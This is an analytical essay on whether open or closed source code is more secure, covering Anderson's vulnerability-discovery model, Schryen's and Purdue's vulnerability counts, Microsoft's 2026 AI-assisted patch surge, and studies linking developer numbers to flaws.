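Large programs improve much more slowly, as a study of IBM's mainframe operating systems had found. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, explain why, using mathematics from thermodynamics. A large program has bugs of every degree of rarity. Its failure rate E, the chance that the next test fails, is the sum of what they all contribute:

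E = Σ q e^(−qt) ≈ K/t

K depends on how good the code was to begin with. After 1,000 tests, the bugs that show up once in ten tests have gone, and those that show up once in a million hardly matter yet. Most failures come from bugs that show up about once in 1,000. After 10,000 tests, most come from bugs that show up about once in 10,000. If the program has about as many of these, it now fails a tenth as often. (The sum in Anderson's main text leaves out the q in front of the exponential, but his appendix includes it.)

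Under the K/t formula, testers have to double their total testing to halve the failure rate. *Raise or Check?* (2026), a paper on fuzzing, cites a similar finding that bugs deep in a program may take exponentially more runs to find than bugs near the surface. The K/t formula holds only when the number of tests is much larger than the initial number of bugs and much smaller than the number of possible inputs. Anderson applies it to vulnerabilities by treating them as one type of bug, with t as the time people have spent testing.

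### Why the source code cancels out

The difficulty factor, λ, is how many times longer it takes to find a flaw without the source code than with it. If λ is 5, a flaw that takes ten minutes to find with the source takes fifty minutes without it.

Suppose that outsiders test an open program for t hours and the maintainers fix whatever they find. An attacker then finds flaws at the rate K/t. If the program is closed, each hour of outside testing is worth only 1/λ of an hour with the source. The outsiders have done the equivalent of t/λ hours, so more flaws remain, and somebody with the source would find them at the rate Kλ/t. But the attacker has no source either, and the attacker's hour is also worth only 1/λ:

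(Kλ/t) × (1/λ) = K/t

This is the same rate as for the open program. The closed program has more flaws, but each is harder to find.

The owner of the closed program therefore depends on keeping the code private. If λ is 5 and the code leaks after 10,000 hours of outside testing, attackers find flaws five times as fast, and honest readers need another 8,000 hours to bring the rate back down. The same happens when an owner opens an old closed program. Hoepman and Jacobs accept this early rise in exposure.

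### When the owner tests too

The two factors cancel only if the honest testers work under the same conditions as the attackers. But the staff of a closed-source company can read the code. Suppose that they test it for T hours before outsiders begin. Each of those hours is worth λ hours of testing without the source, so the attacker's rate is

K/(λT + t) if the program is closed

K/(T + t) if it is open

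Anderson does not write out this pair of formulas, but they follow from his model. The numbers below are an illustration, not his data.

If λ is 10, T is 1,000 hours and t is 5,000 hours, the attacker's rate is K/15,000 for the closed program and K/6,000 for the open one, two and a half times as high. Opening the code lowers the attacker's rate only if it raises outside testing above 14,000 hours, nearly three times the original amount. If λ is only 2, the closed program's rate is K/7,000, and outside testing only has to exceed 6,000 hours.

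In general, opening the code has to attract more than (λ − 1)T extra hours of outside help to make up for the lost secrecy, so the threshold rises the more thoroughly the owner has tested. A company that runs AI systems over its private source adds to T. Cheap AI review therefore strengthens the case for staying closed, unless AI also lowers λ by making binaries easier to understand.

Anderson thought that the owner's testing would rarely matter much. A large company might have dozens of people test a product for a year and then send it to tens of thousands of beta testers. He argued that the beta testers' work would soon far outweigh the staff's, even if λ were 100. Suppose that 50 employees and 50,000 outsiders each test for 2,000 hours. With λ at 100, attackers would then find flaws only about 10% faster in the open version than in the closed one.

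But the swamping argument works better for crashes than for security, because it counts every hour of beta testing as a search for vulnerabilities. Ordinary use hardly ever exposes one, as Laurie pointed out. If only 1% of the outsiders' hours go into looking for security flaws, attackers find them ten times as fast in the open version.

### Where Anderson expects a difference

In a revised version of his paper, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson (2005) compares his result to a theorem about auctions. Under ideal conditions, any well-behaved type of auction raises the same amount on average. Yet when European governments auctioned radio spectrum to phone companies, small differences in the rules had huge effects. Britain and Denmark raised enormous sums, while the Netherlands and Austria raised very little. Economists can use the theorem to work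 out which conditions matter, and Anderson hoped people would use his result in the same way. He lists more than a dozen conditions that could upset the equivalence between open and closed systems.

Whether openness helps depends partly on how willing the owner is to repair flaws. IBM used to fix mainframe bugs the eighth time somebody reported them. Anderson's team had often dealt with security vendors who kept quiet about bugs and shipped a patch only when forced to, for example by television publicity. The team once gave a vendor nine months' notice before publishing a flaw, and the vendor spent all nine arguing about which department was to blame. Commercial deadlines also do harm, and Microsoft tolerated more serious bugs as a product's shipping date approached. A company with few programmers, however, has a good reason to keep its source closed, because testers with access to it would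 report many more bugs for them to fix.

How much useful testing a program gets also depends on the testers' motives. Volunteers mostly fix what irritates them, so Anderson doubted that they would study the smart-card drivers in Linux as closely as an enemy government might. Users may also leave testing to each other, since everyone benefits from a bug report no matter who sends it. Hostile testers tend to find more than evaluators paid by the vendor. For example, when Sky TV encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek*, students in Germany, who had no legal way to watch it, worked hard to break the encryption.

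Open code can give attackers a temporary advantage. After a researcher publishes a new type of attack, anyone can search the Linux source to see whether it applies, while checking Windows requires building test cases. Even a temporary advantage may matter, because attackers have only a limited time before most people patch.

Open projects may also start with better code, and so a lower K, if their programmers are more skilled or take more care because others will read their work. As rough evidence, Anderson notes that Windows and Linux each had about 50 reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users and so should have been that much more reliable. He infers that Linux had better code or more effective testers.

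His formula doesn't support this. With 20 times as many testing hours, Windows would have a twentieth as many flaws per hour of testing, but people would also test it for 20 times as many hours each year. Two programs of the same age and initial quality should therefore have the same number of flaws per year, however many users each has.

### Whether the assumptions hold

Anderson assumes that a program has many independent flaws, that people find them at random, and that somebody fixes each one as soon as it is found. He also assumes that attackers and defenders gain equally from the source code.

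The number of flaws matters because λ cancels only if the failure rate falls as 1/t. Suppose a small program has a single vulnerability that takes an average of 1,000 hours to find by reading the source. After 5,000 hours of outside testing, the chance that the flaw remains is less than 1% if the code is open, but 61% if it is closed and λ is 10. An attacker is then about nine times as likely to find the flaw in the closed program in any given hour, even though it is ten times harder to find there. Raymond's view is right for a program like this, provided that it gets those 5,000 hours of testing.

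Openness would help attackers more than defenders in an extreme case that Anderson describes. A system has a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to find. An attacker needs only about 1,000 hours to find one of them. Defenders who search for a million hours find about 1,000 flaws, or 0.1% of the total, and will almost certainly miss the one that the attacker uses. Anderson concludes that many rare flaws favour attack over defence. Although he doesn't say so, they also favour closed code, because opening the code would make attackers λ times faster, while even a large increase in honest testing would remove hardly any of the flaws.

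Real programs probably fall somewhere between these cases, and the evidence that they follow K/t is poor. If they did, the total number of flaws found would climb quickly at first and then ever more slowly. *An Independent Validation of Vulnerability Discovery Models* (Nguyen and Massacci, 2012) compared this curve with the published flaws in 17 releases of Firefox, Chrome and Internet Explorer. The curve failed the paper's statistical test for 16 releases, and the result for the other, Internet Explorer 7, was inconclusive. In several releases, people kept finding flaws at a nearly steady rate.

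But Nguyen and Massacci measured time in months since release, whereas t in the model is the amount of testing. If the number of people looking for flaws grows every month, a program that follows K/t can still produce a steady stream of published flaws. Their result counts against the formula only if the amount of testing stayed roughly constant each month.

Flaws are not always independent either, because finding one can show people where to look for the next. Banks protect cash-machine PINs with special cryptographic processors, which hardly anyone outside the payment industry studied for about 20 years. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology lost most of its value as a defence, according to Anderson. A closed system that has seemed safe for decades may therefore fail all at once.

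The result holds even if attackers are more skilled than defenders, because a skilled attacker finds more flaws in both open and closed programs. But it requires that access to the source code speed up both sides by the same factor. If access makes attackers ten times faster and honest testers only five times faster, attackers will find flaws twice as fast in the open program as in the closed one.

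AI systems can be much better at attackers' work than at defenders', or the reverse. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 0.60 for attack and 0.22 for repair, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.13 for attack and 0.23 for repair, and Qwen3.8 Max scored 0.53 for attack and 0 for repair. The two tasks were scored differently, so these numbers don't prove that attack is easier, but they make it risky to assume that a tool that speeds up one side will speed up the other equally.

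Some hours of testing also find more than others. Brady and colleagues observe that a second tester often quickly finds important bugs in a program that the first had tested until few failures remained. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion with a simple mathematical model, in which creative testers find more vulnerabilities than faster but less creative ones. In the worked example, outsiders who look where the staff did not might therefore make up for the lost secrecy in far fewer than 14,000 hours, but an attacker who looks there has the same advantage.

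Openness may also change who does the testing. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, model hackers who choose which system to examine. Examining an open system takes no effort, while examining a closed one takes some. Criminals usually earn more from a flaw than honest researchers do, so they are more willing to make that effort and are a larger share of the hackers who examine closed systems. Park and Park prove that, if there are enough hackers and some criminal rewards are very large, a criminal is more likely to be the first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one.

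The proof needs at least some honest hackers who can examine open code without expense or effort. It also leaves out testing by the owner's staff and whatever happens after somebody finds a flaw. Staff testing can determine whether closing a program raises or lowers the attacker's rate. Suppose that closing the program in the worked example drives away every honest outsider. With λ at 2, the attacker's rate triples from K/6,000 to K/2,000. With λ at 10, it falls to K/10,000.

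Slow repairs don't necessarily favour either side. If an owner always waits for the eighth report before fixing a bug, the attacker's rate becomes 8K/t, whether the code is open or closed. But if the programmers already have a backlog, opening the code brings in more reports but no more repairs, while attackers still get the full benefit of reading it. The maintainers of curl may be close to this point.

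*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) also shows that speeding up both sides equally can help attackers. In the paper's baseline case, the attackers' net growth rate is 0.15, defenders discover flaws at a rate of 0.25 and patch them at 0.20, and the model predicts 34 exploits in total. Doubling both sides' capabilities raises the attackers' net growth rate to 0.55, discovery to 0.50 and patching to 1.20. Defenders then patch quickly enough but discover flaws too slowly, so the expected number of exploits grows without limit. The example is about more capable AI, but access to source code might have the same effect if it speeds up both sides.

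Whether a program is safer open or closed thus depends mostly on how much outsiders would test it either way, how large λ is, and how fast flaws get repaired. If λ is close to 1, secrecy gives little protection, so a modest amount of extra testing justifies opening the code. If λ is 10 and the owner's staff test thoroughly, a few interested volunteers won't be enough to justify opening it. Even thousands of hours of outside testing won't make the program safer if nobody repairs the flaws.

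## What vulnerability counts show

In Anderson's model, the answer depends on facts about particular programs, and most researchers who have compared real programs have counted their published flaws. The broadest comparison seems to be Schryen's. His *Security of Open Source and Closed Source Software* (2009) examined eight open-source and nine closed-source packages. His 2011 article, *Is open source security a myth*, added data on which of the flaws had been left unpatched.

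### Schryen's 17 packages

Schryen chose the packages by hand. Many programs have too few published flaws to analyse, and many have no counterpart of the other kind (open or closed source), so he looked for widely used programs that do similar jobs.

| Type | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Operating systems | Red Hat Linux, Debian Linux | Windows 2000, Windows XP, Mac OS X |
| Browsers | Firefox | Internet Explorer |
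| Email programs | Thunderbird | Outlook Express |
| Office software | OpenOffice | Microsoft Office |
| Web servers | Apache | Internet Information Services |
| Databases | MySQL, PostgreSQL | Oracle, DB2 |

He left out Outlook because it does much more than Thunderbird, and Windows Vista because it was only two years old. The flaw data came from the US National Vulnerability Database as it stood on 31 January 2009. He checked by hand which versions each flaw affected and dropped the few flaws where the sources disagreed.

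Schryen's first measure was the mean time between disclosures, which is the number of days since a package's release divided by the number of flaws published since then. A package released 1,000 days ago with 50 published flaws has a mean time of 20 days. In half of the cases, people published flaws in open software more often, so its mean time was shorter. The other cases showed no difference. Schryen warned against reading this as a ranking of security, because large and popular programs probably attract more people looking for flaws, and he had reliable figures for program size in only a few cases.

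He then found that the total number of flaws rose in a nearly straight line in 12 of the 17 packages. The 2009 paper gives 14, probably because it also includes packages with a "piecewise linear" pattern, in which flaws appear at one steady rate for a while and then at another. Open and closed packages showed the same patterns. So did open projects that welcome any volunteer and those that a small group controls, the two ways of working that Raymond had contrasted. As with Nguyen and Massacci's browsers, a growing number of people searching for flaws could also produce such a line.

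Oracle's record shows how much the timing of publication can affect vulnerability counts. For the first 202 days after Oracle's database was released, the catalogue listed no flaws in it. Then ten appeared on 4 August 2004. Schryen thought that people had found them much earlier and that Oracle, MITRE or NIST had delayed publication.

The closed packages did worse on severity. The median of the packages' median CVSS scores was 5.7 for open software and 6.8 for closed. Highly severe flaws made up 30.28% of the total in the typical open package and 45.95% in the typical closed one. For the difference in scores, p was 0.11, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up about 11% of the time if open and closed software did not really differ. For the share of highly severe flaws, p was 0.06. Both values are above the usual significance threshold of 0.05, so Schryen reported no significant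 difference in either measure.

Closed software also left a larger share of its flaws unpatched, with a median of 30.4% against 17.6% for open software. But the closed packages varied much more, with a standard deviation of 24.7 percentage points against 6.9. The open packages ranged from 12% to just over 26%, while Microsoft's products alone covered most of the closed packages' range. Microsoft had left unpatched 4% of the published flaws in Office 2003, about a third of those in Windows 2000 and XP, half of those in its web server and two-thirds of those in Internet Explorer and Outlook Express. The flaws it left unpatched were mostly the less severe ones. Schryen concluded that the particular vendor's policy matters more than whether the code is open.

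### Why "no significant difference" is weak evidence

Seventeen packages are too few for these results to prove that open and closed software are equally secure. Schryen used the Mann-Whitney U test, which in effect compares every open package with every closed one, making 72 pairs. If there were no real difference, the closed package should be worse in about 36 of them. For the difference to be significant, it has to be worse in about 57.

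If closed packages really were worse in seven pairs out of ten, the difference would be large enough to matter to a buyer. But on average they would be worse in about 50 of the 72 pairs here, which is too few to be statistically significant. By a rough calculation that assumes normally distributed scores, a study of this size would miss such a difference about 70% of the time. Both severity gaps favour open software, and a p-value of 0.06 is a reason to collect more data.

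The comparison also has problems that adding more packages would not fix. Six of the nine closed packages were Microsoft's, so it largely compares Microsoft with everyone else. Microsoft might have had more severe flaws because of its own habits, or because attackers concentrated on the most popular products.

Severity figures also depend on which flaws vendors choose to publish. Suppose an open and a closed product each have 100 known flaws, 30 of them highly severe. The open project publishes all 100, while the closed vendor quietly fixes 35 of the lesser flaws and publishes the other 65. Highly severe flaws then make up 30% of the open record and 46% of the closed one, although the two products are equally good. That is almost exactly the gap Schryen found. Quiet repairs could distort his patch figures too, since he counted a flaw as unpatched if he could find no information about a patch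 by the end of February 2009.

### The Purdue studies and two scanning companies

A few years earlier, Sridhar, Altinkemer and Rees (2005) of Purdue University had made a narrower comparison in *Software Vulnerabilities*, using flaws in operating systems from January 2001 to May 2004. On average, a new flaw appeared every 4.64 days in the open systems and every 4.82 days in the closed ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They had expected fewer flaws per month in the open systems.

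The paper concludes that the two kinds of software contain almost the same number of vulnerabilities, but its data cannot support this. Each average gap between flaws is for a whole group of products, so adding another version of Linux to the open group would shorten that group's gap without making any system less secure. Open operating systems also had far fewer users, with 1% to 3% of the market by the paper's figures, compared with about 95% for closed ones. Equal counts could therefore mean that the open code was worse, since so few users found as many flaws, or that its users looked much harder.

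Open-source developers patched flaws somewhat faster than closed-source developers, taking 34.3 days on average against 38.9. This result is shaky because the researchers did not know the discovery date for 170 of their 624 flaws and filled the gaps with random values drawn from a fitted curve. Among the flaws with known dates, the advantage was larger, 33.8 days against 42.4, and statistically significant.

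*Vulnerabilities and Risk Management of Open Source Software* (Altinkemer, Rees and Sridhar, 2006) splits the same data by severity, type of harm and whether an attacker could exploit the flaw remotely. Highly severe flaws made up 49% of flaws in open-source software and 54% in closed-source software, a much smaller gap than Schryen's. Open-source developers patched highly severe flaws faster, while closed-source vendors were faster with flaws that exposed confidential information. Neither result means much. They were the only two of the paper's nine patch-time comparisons to meet its threshold of p < 0.10, and they point in opposite directions. About one of the nine would be expected to meet that threshold by chance if there were no real differences.

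Companies that scan source code can avoid some of these problems, because they apply the same tool to open-source and proprietary code and do not depend on anyone publishing a flaw. Coverity, which sells such a scanner, reported for 2013 that open-source code had 0.59 defects per thousand lines and proprietary code had 0.72. But most defects of this kind are not vulnerabilities. The sample was also limited to developers who cared enough about defects to look for them, since the open-source projects had signed up for Coverity's free service and the companies had bought its product. And a project that has used the scanner for years will have fixed much of what the scanner can detect, even if other flaws remain.

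Another scanning company, Veracode, found hardly any difference. It checked applications for a list of the 25 most dangerous programming errors, and 39% of the open-source ones and 38% of the commercial ones reached an acceptable score, according to Internet News' *Is Open Source Software More Secure?* (2010).

Nobody seems to have published a broad comparison of this kind since 2020. Newer evidence of a different sort comes from a company that suddenly searched its own closed code much harder than before.

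### Microsoft searches its own code

Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes MDASH, a scanner that examines a codebase with more than 100 specialised AI agents running on several models. Some agents read the source code and propose possible flaws. Others argue for and against each proposal, especially about whether an attacker could reach the faulty code. The system then merges duplicates and, where it can, builds an input that triggers the flaw, so that programmers spend less time on false alarms.

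In May 2026 Microsoft credited MDASH with helping its researchers find 16 new flaws in Windows networking and login code. One was in the service that negotiates encrypted connections. The service copied a record without copying a piece of memory that the record pointed to, and later released that memory twice. An attacker could exploit this with two packets, without logging in, to run code with very high privileges. The mistake involved six source files, and the best evidence for it was a correct version of the same step elsewhere in the code. Outsiders with only the binary would have had to reconstruct all of this code before they could find the flaw, so the difficulty factor was probably large in this case.

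Microsoft also reports that MDASH found all 21 flaws the company had planted in a sample driver, with no false alarms in that run. Microsoft had never published the driver, so the models could not have learned the answers in training. In the company's tests on older versions of two Windows components, the scanner found 27 of the 28 flaws that Microsoft had confirmed over five years in one component, and all seven in the other.

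Those last results may make MDASH look better than it is. Microsoft designed the agents by studying past vulnerabilities and their patches, which may have included some of the flaws in the test. It had also written a special add-on for the component with 28 flaws. A scanner could find nearly all the known flaws and still miss most of the unknown ones. Microsoft cautions that the results do not predict how well MDASH will do on future flaws.

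In July Microsoft's *Evolving Windows vulnerability management to meet the speed of AI-powered discovery* (2026) warned customers to expect larger security releases, and these soon followed. The table's monthly counts of fixes come from *同比增 1860.32%* (2026) by the Chinese technology site IT之家, which took them from BleepingComputer. The last column shows how many flaws in Microsoft's own products attackers were already using when the fix came out.

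| Month | Fixes in 2025 | Fixes in 2026 | Already exploited in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 130 | 622 | 2 |
| August | 111 | 421 | 1 |
| September | 86 | 974 | 2 |
| October | 172 | 1,411 | 1 |
| November | 63 | 1,235 | 1 |

Microsoft fixed more flaws in October than in all of 2025, when it fixed just over 1,100 (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). The October total was also higher than that of any earlier full year. The previous annual record was 1,261, in 2020 (Krebs on Security, 2026).

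It isn't clear how many of these flaws MDASH found. Microsoft also uses other AI tools, and outsiders still send in reports. For example, eight of July's flaws came through the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys vulnerabilities from researchers and passes them to vendors.

### What goes into a count

Even the number of fixes in a single month is open to argument. For November 2026, careful people arrived at four different totals.

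Microsoft's release notes list 1,094 flaws, but Splashtop's *November 2026 Patch Tuesday* (2026) notes that its severity ratings cover only 1,093. IT之家's figure of 1,235 equals that 1,093 plus 142 flaws in the Edge browser. *For November, Patch Tuesday means a to-do list that starts with Outlook* (Lambert, 2026) gets 1,240 by adding 165 flaws in Chromium, the open-source base of Edge, to the 1,094 and leaving out 19 entries for Azure and open-source components. All of these totals leave out 108 flaws that, according to IT之家, Microsoft had fixed earlier in the month, including 82 in Mariner, its own version of Linux.

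The counts for July 2026 disagree even more. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Shatters Patch Tuesday Record With 974 CVE Fixes in September 2026* (2026) gives 570 fixes. Zero Day Initiative's *The July 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) gives 621, excluding about 480 more in Chromium and Edge. Including those would bring the total to roughly 1,100, nearly twice Infosecurity Magazine's number.

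This matters for any comparison of open and closed software, because closed vendors' products now contain a great deal of open code. A researcher who counts the Chromium flaws against Microsoft is blaming a closed-source company for flaws in an open-source project, but leaving them out omits flaws that affect people who use Microsoft's browser.

The share of critical flaws changed along with the totals. In September, Microsoft rated 119 of the 974 flaws critical, or 12%. In October, Krebs on Security counted at least 78 critical flaws among more than 1,400, or under 6%, and November's share was about the same. Microsoft's products can't have become half as dangerous in a month, but the company may have fixed the worst findings first, or the scanners may have moved on to less exposed code. The share of severe flaws, one of the measures Schryen used to compare open and closed software, can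 therefore halve for reasons unrelated to how well the software was written.

### Whether attackers exploited more

The number of flaws that attackers were already exploiting did not rise with the number of fixes. Between July and October, monthly fixes more than doubled, while exploited flaws fell from two to one. Over the five months in the table, seven of the 4,663 fixes, or about 0.15%, were for exploited flaws. Rapid7 (2026) reports that Microsoft knew of no exploitation of any of the 200 flaws it fixed in June.

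These counts miss some attacks. According to Rapid7, several flaws fixed in May had no known exploitation when the patches came out, but CISA added them to its list of exploited vulnerabilities within days. The counts can also omit a flaw because of whose code it is in. November's Chrome zero-day also affected Edge, but Microsoft's tally of one does not include it.

CISA's list of exploited flaws had 26 Microsoft entries for 2026 by mid-October, an analyst at the security firm Fortra told Krebs on Security. Microsoft had fixed more than 4,000 flaws by then, so the ratio was about 0.6%, although some of the 26 may be older flaws that attackers had only recently begun exploiting. Without a figure for the same period in 2025, we can't tell whether the number of exploited Microsoft flaws rose or fell.

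Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative warns against taking comfort from the low numbers. Quoted in *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday* (Otto, 2026), he argues that attackers are using fewer zero-days but have not reduced their attacks. He thinks they now do better by using AI to study patches than by searching closed software for new flaws. If so, a month with 1,000 patches gives them 1,000 places to look. Childs gives no figures for this judgement, but it suggests that closed code still slows down an attacker who has AI, at least until the vendor ships a fix.

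### Hidden flaws and the comparison with open code

Most of the flaws that Microsoft fixed in 2026 must have been in its products for some time, since the company can't have introduced five years' worth of flaws in a few months. If 4,000 of them were already there in 2025, the roughly 1,100 that Microsoft fixed that year were only about a fifth of those we now know were present, and nobody knows how many more remain. The count of published flaws in 2025 therefore greatly understated how many Microsoft's closed code contained.

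Schryen's first measure, the average time between published flaws, would have been badly misleading here. Across all of Microsoft's products, it fell from about seven hours in the first eleven months of 2025 to about an hour and a half in the same months of 2026. That fivefold change came mostly from more intensive searching, and it is much larger than the differences of perhaps 10% or 50% that the studies of open and closed software were trying to detect.

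The low number of exploited flaws is some evidence that secrecy had been working, or at least that attackers had not found most of these flaws either. But many of the flaws may have been of little use to attackers. More than 500 of those fixed in November only help an attacker who already has some access to the machine. Criminals who have a reliable way in also have little reason to look for more.

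Chromium, which is open source, had a surge in reported flaws at the same time, so the surge in Windows flaws doesn't make Windows worse than an open system. By the June release, Microsoft had already passed along 360 browser fixes that month, about ten times the usual number according to Rapid7. There were so many that Microsoft stopped listing Chromium's flaws individually in its security guide. Both systems still had flaws to find, despite years of public access to Chromium's code and years of work on Windows by Microsoft's staff.

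The counts cannot show whether outsiders would have found the flaws in Windows ten years earlier if its code had been open, or whether attackers would have found them first. Comparing the code as it stands today would require running the same scanner for the same number of hours on Windows and on an open system of similar size, and publishing everything it found in both, which nobody appears to have done.

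## Whether more contributors mean fewer vulnerabilities

Windows and Linux differ in so many ways that comparing their flaw counts gives only weak evidence about the effect of openness. Researchers can avoid some of these differences by comparing files within one open program. The files share a licence and most of their users, but many programmers have worked on some and only one on others. If Raymond's law holds for security, the files with the most programmers should have the fewest vulnerabilities.

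Meneely and Williams (2009), in *Secure open source collaboration*, made this comparison for the kernel, or core, of Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4 and found the reverse. Files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times as likely to have a known vulnerability as files with fewer developers, as Alexopoulos, Meneely and colleagues recall in *Who are Vulnerability Reporters?*

### How the kernel study worked

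*Evaluating a Suite of Developer Activity Metrics as Measures of Security Vulnerabilities* (2008), an earlier report on the same kernel, explains how Meneely and Williams linked flaws to files. When somebody reports a vulnerability, Red Hat's security team records it in its bug database and patches the version that customers already have. Meneely and Williams went through these records by hand and marked a file as vulnerable if it needed a patch. They left out flaws that a later patch had introduced. By July 2008, more than three years after the release, they had 205 vulnerable files, or 2% of the total. They called the other files "neutral" because nobody knows whether those files are secure.

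Meneely and Williams identified developers from the kernel's change history, which showed 557 people working on 10,454 files in roughly the 15 months before the release. Because they counted developers before the release and vulnerabilities after it, programmers who later fixed a flaw can't have inflated the developer count.

They also measured how the developers were connected. In their example, Andy, Kelly and Phil all change file B, while Lucas, Sarah and Ben share files C, D and E. Only file A, which Andy and Lucas both change, connects the two groups. The link between Andy and Lucas therefore carries the shortest routes between all nine pairs of developers from different groups, while no other link carries more than four routes. A high number marks a file that two otherwise separate groups both change. Another measure reflects divided attention, rising when a file's developers are also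 changing many other files.

Vulnerable files scored higher on both measures. Meneely reports in his 2011 dissertation, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, that they averaged 124 on the measure of separate groups in the updated kernel data, against 18 for neutral files. This partly favours Raymond, who expected people to benefit from each other's different perspectives, because groups that hardly work together get less of that benefit.

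The 2010 replication added 18 months of newly discovered kernel flaws and two more open programs, the programming language PHP and the network analyser Wireshark. In all three, files that six or more developers had changed were at least four times as likely to be vulnerable as the rest, according to RIT's *Publications*, a page of abstracts at the Rochester Institute of Technology, which Meneely later joined. His dissertation gives more detail:

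| | Linux kernel | PHP | Wireshark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 557 | 84 | 19 |
| Files studied | 10,454 | 776 | 2,541 |
| Vulnerable files | 284 | 44 | 67 |
| Average developers per vulnerable file | 5.0 | 6 | 6 |
| Average developers per neutral file | 2.2 | 1 | 3 |
| Cut-off for "many developers" | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Share of files above the cut-off that were vulnerable | 44.4% | 42.3% | 13.7% |
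| Share of all vulnerable files that were above the cut-off | 9.5% | 26.8% | 37.8% |

The famous kernel result concerns very few files. In the updated data, 44.4% of the files with nine or more developers were vulnerable (about 27 of 60), roughly 15 times the 2.9% rate for the other files. More than 90% of the vulnerable files had eight developers or fewer.

### Why this does not show that contributors cause flaws

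Programmers keep returning to files that are large, complicated and central to a program, and such files would probably have more flaws whoever worked on them. Attackers and researchers also search hardest in code that outsiders can reach, for example over a network. *The Popularity Hypothesis in Software Security* (2025) cautions that studies of this kind cover only reported issues.

File size alone can produce the pattern. The table below describes an invented program in which the number of developers has no effect on whether a file is vulnerable. Short files have 100 lines and a 1% chance of being vulnerable, while long files have 2,000 lines and a 20% chance. More developers work on the long files.

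| Files | Number | Vulnerable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, up to eight developers | 8,900 | 89 | 1% |
| Short, nine or more developers | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| Long, up to eight developers | 600 | 120 | 20% |
| Long, nine or more developers | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| All files, up to eight developers | 9,500 | 209 | 2.2% |
| All files, nine or more developers | 500 | 81 | 16.2% |

A researcher who did not account for file length would find that files with nine or more developers were seven times as likely to be vulnerable as other files, but removing developers would not make any of those files safer.

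In the Linux kernel, vulnerable files averaged 676 lines, and files with no known vulnerabilities averaged 272. Meneely and Williams found that a file's length predicted whether it was vulnerable nearly as well as the number of developers did. A rule based on length flagged 15.2% of all files and caught 47.8% of the vulnerable ones, while a rule based on the number of developers flagged 10.2% and caught 45.9%.

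Length probably doesn't explain everything, though. The measure of separate groups identified 27 vulnerable files that the length rule missed. If the chance of a vulnerability rises in proportion to length, the files with the most developers would have to be, on average, sixteen times as long as the others for length alone to produce a sixteenfold gap.

The number of changes is another possible explanation. Vulnerable kernel files had been changed an average of 14.2 times before the release, compared with 4.0 times for neutral files. A file with many developers has usually been changed many times, and each change can introduce a mistake.

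Some evidence suggests that it matters who makes a change. In 2013, Meneely and five colleagues traced 68 vulnerabilities in the Apache web server to the 124 changes that introduced them. According to RIT's abstract, a change was twice as likely to introduce a vulnerability if its author was new to that code. The changes that introduced vulnerabilities were also, on average, more than twice as large as the others, so size may explain part of the difference.

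Closed projects can have the same problem. Meneely cites research on Windows Vista in which files that many developers had worked on failed more often. He and his colleagues also studied a Cisco networking product over five years. Larger teams and steady growth were followed by better quality, while periods of accelerating growth were followed by worse quality. These studies measured general failures and quality, which may not reflect security. But they suggest that the risk comes from how a team divides and coordinates its work, which has little to do with whether outsiders can read the code.

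### People who write code and people who review it

The crowd Raymond described included many people who tested the program without writing any of it. A count of programmers excludes these testers and includes people who can add flaws as well as remove them. A fairer test of his claim would look at people who only check the code.

Meneely and seven colleagues tested this in 2014 with Chromium, where programmers review each other's changes. They analysed 159,254 reviews and 667 vulnerabilities found after release. According to RIT's abstract, files that more developers had reviewed were more likely to be vulnerable, even allowing for file size. But files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously taken part in reviews that fixed a vulnerability. The researchers concluded that the main risk factors were reviewers' lack of security experience and unfamiliarity with one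 another.

Programmers probably ask more people to check changes that worry them, which may explain why files with more reviewers had more vulnerabilities. The same habit makes the result about experience more convincing. If projects send their riskiest code to reviewers with security experience, those files should have more vulnerabilities than average, but they had fewer.

Most reviewers also seem to look for problems other than security flaws. *A security perspective on code review* examined 114 recorded security issues in Chromium and 71 that reviews had missed. Only about 1% of the reviewers' comments in these cases addressed security. A file reviewed by nine people may get no security review if all nine check only whether a feature works.

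Suppose an ordinary reviewer has a 2% chance of noticing a certain flaw and an expert has a 30% chance. Ten ordinary reviewers working independently would catch it about 18% of the time, and it would take 18 of them to match the one expert. Adding reviewers helps in this example, but a project that can choose its reviewers gains much more from choosing experts. An open project can't choose its outside readers, though it may attract experts it could never have hired.

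### Tests on ordinary bugs

Two other studies tested Raymond's law directly but did not look specifically at vulnerabilities. In *How many eyeballs does a bug need?*, Datta, Sarkar and colleagues (2014) studied 1,016 Android bugs that belonged to 73 developers. They linked two developers if both were responsible for similar bugs, then tested whether well-connected developers resolved their bugs faster.

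Each extra link was associated with a resolution time about three days shorter, against an average of 69 days. But developers who sat between otherwise separate colleagues took longer. The evidence for this second result is weak, because the estimate is only 1.7 times its standard error and would not be significant at the usual threshold in a two-sided test. The full model explained 17% of the variation between developers.

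The study provides little evidence about finding flaws, because it measures time only from when a bug is reported. Datta and colleagues also excluded bugs that took more than a year to resolve, assuming that these had attracted little attention. Including them would have been a good test of whether attention makes a difference. The study weakly supports the claim that developers fix known bugs faster when they share the work with others who handle similar ones.

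*Linus's Law: More Eyes Fewer Flaws in Open Source Projects* (Favato, Ishitani and colleagues, 2019) found no evidence for the law in projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, although its subtitle suggests otherwise. In seven popular Java projects, files with more developers had more flaws. In almost 100 Python projects, the study found no correlation between flaws and the number of forks, which are copies of a project that people make to work on it.

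Automated tools found the flaws, with the same strengths and limits as in the scanning companies' comparisons. A fork is also a poor sign that anyone has read the code, since people can copy a project and never open it. Longer files could explain the Java result, as they could the kernel result.

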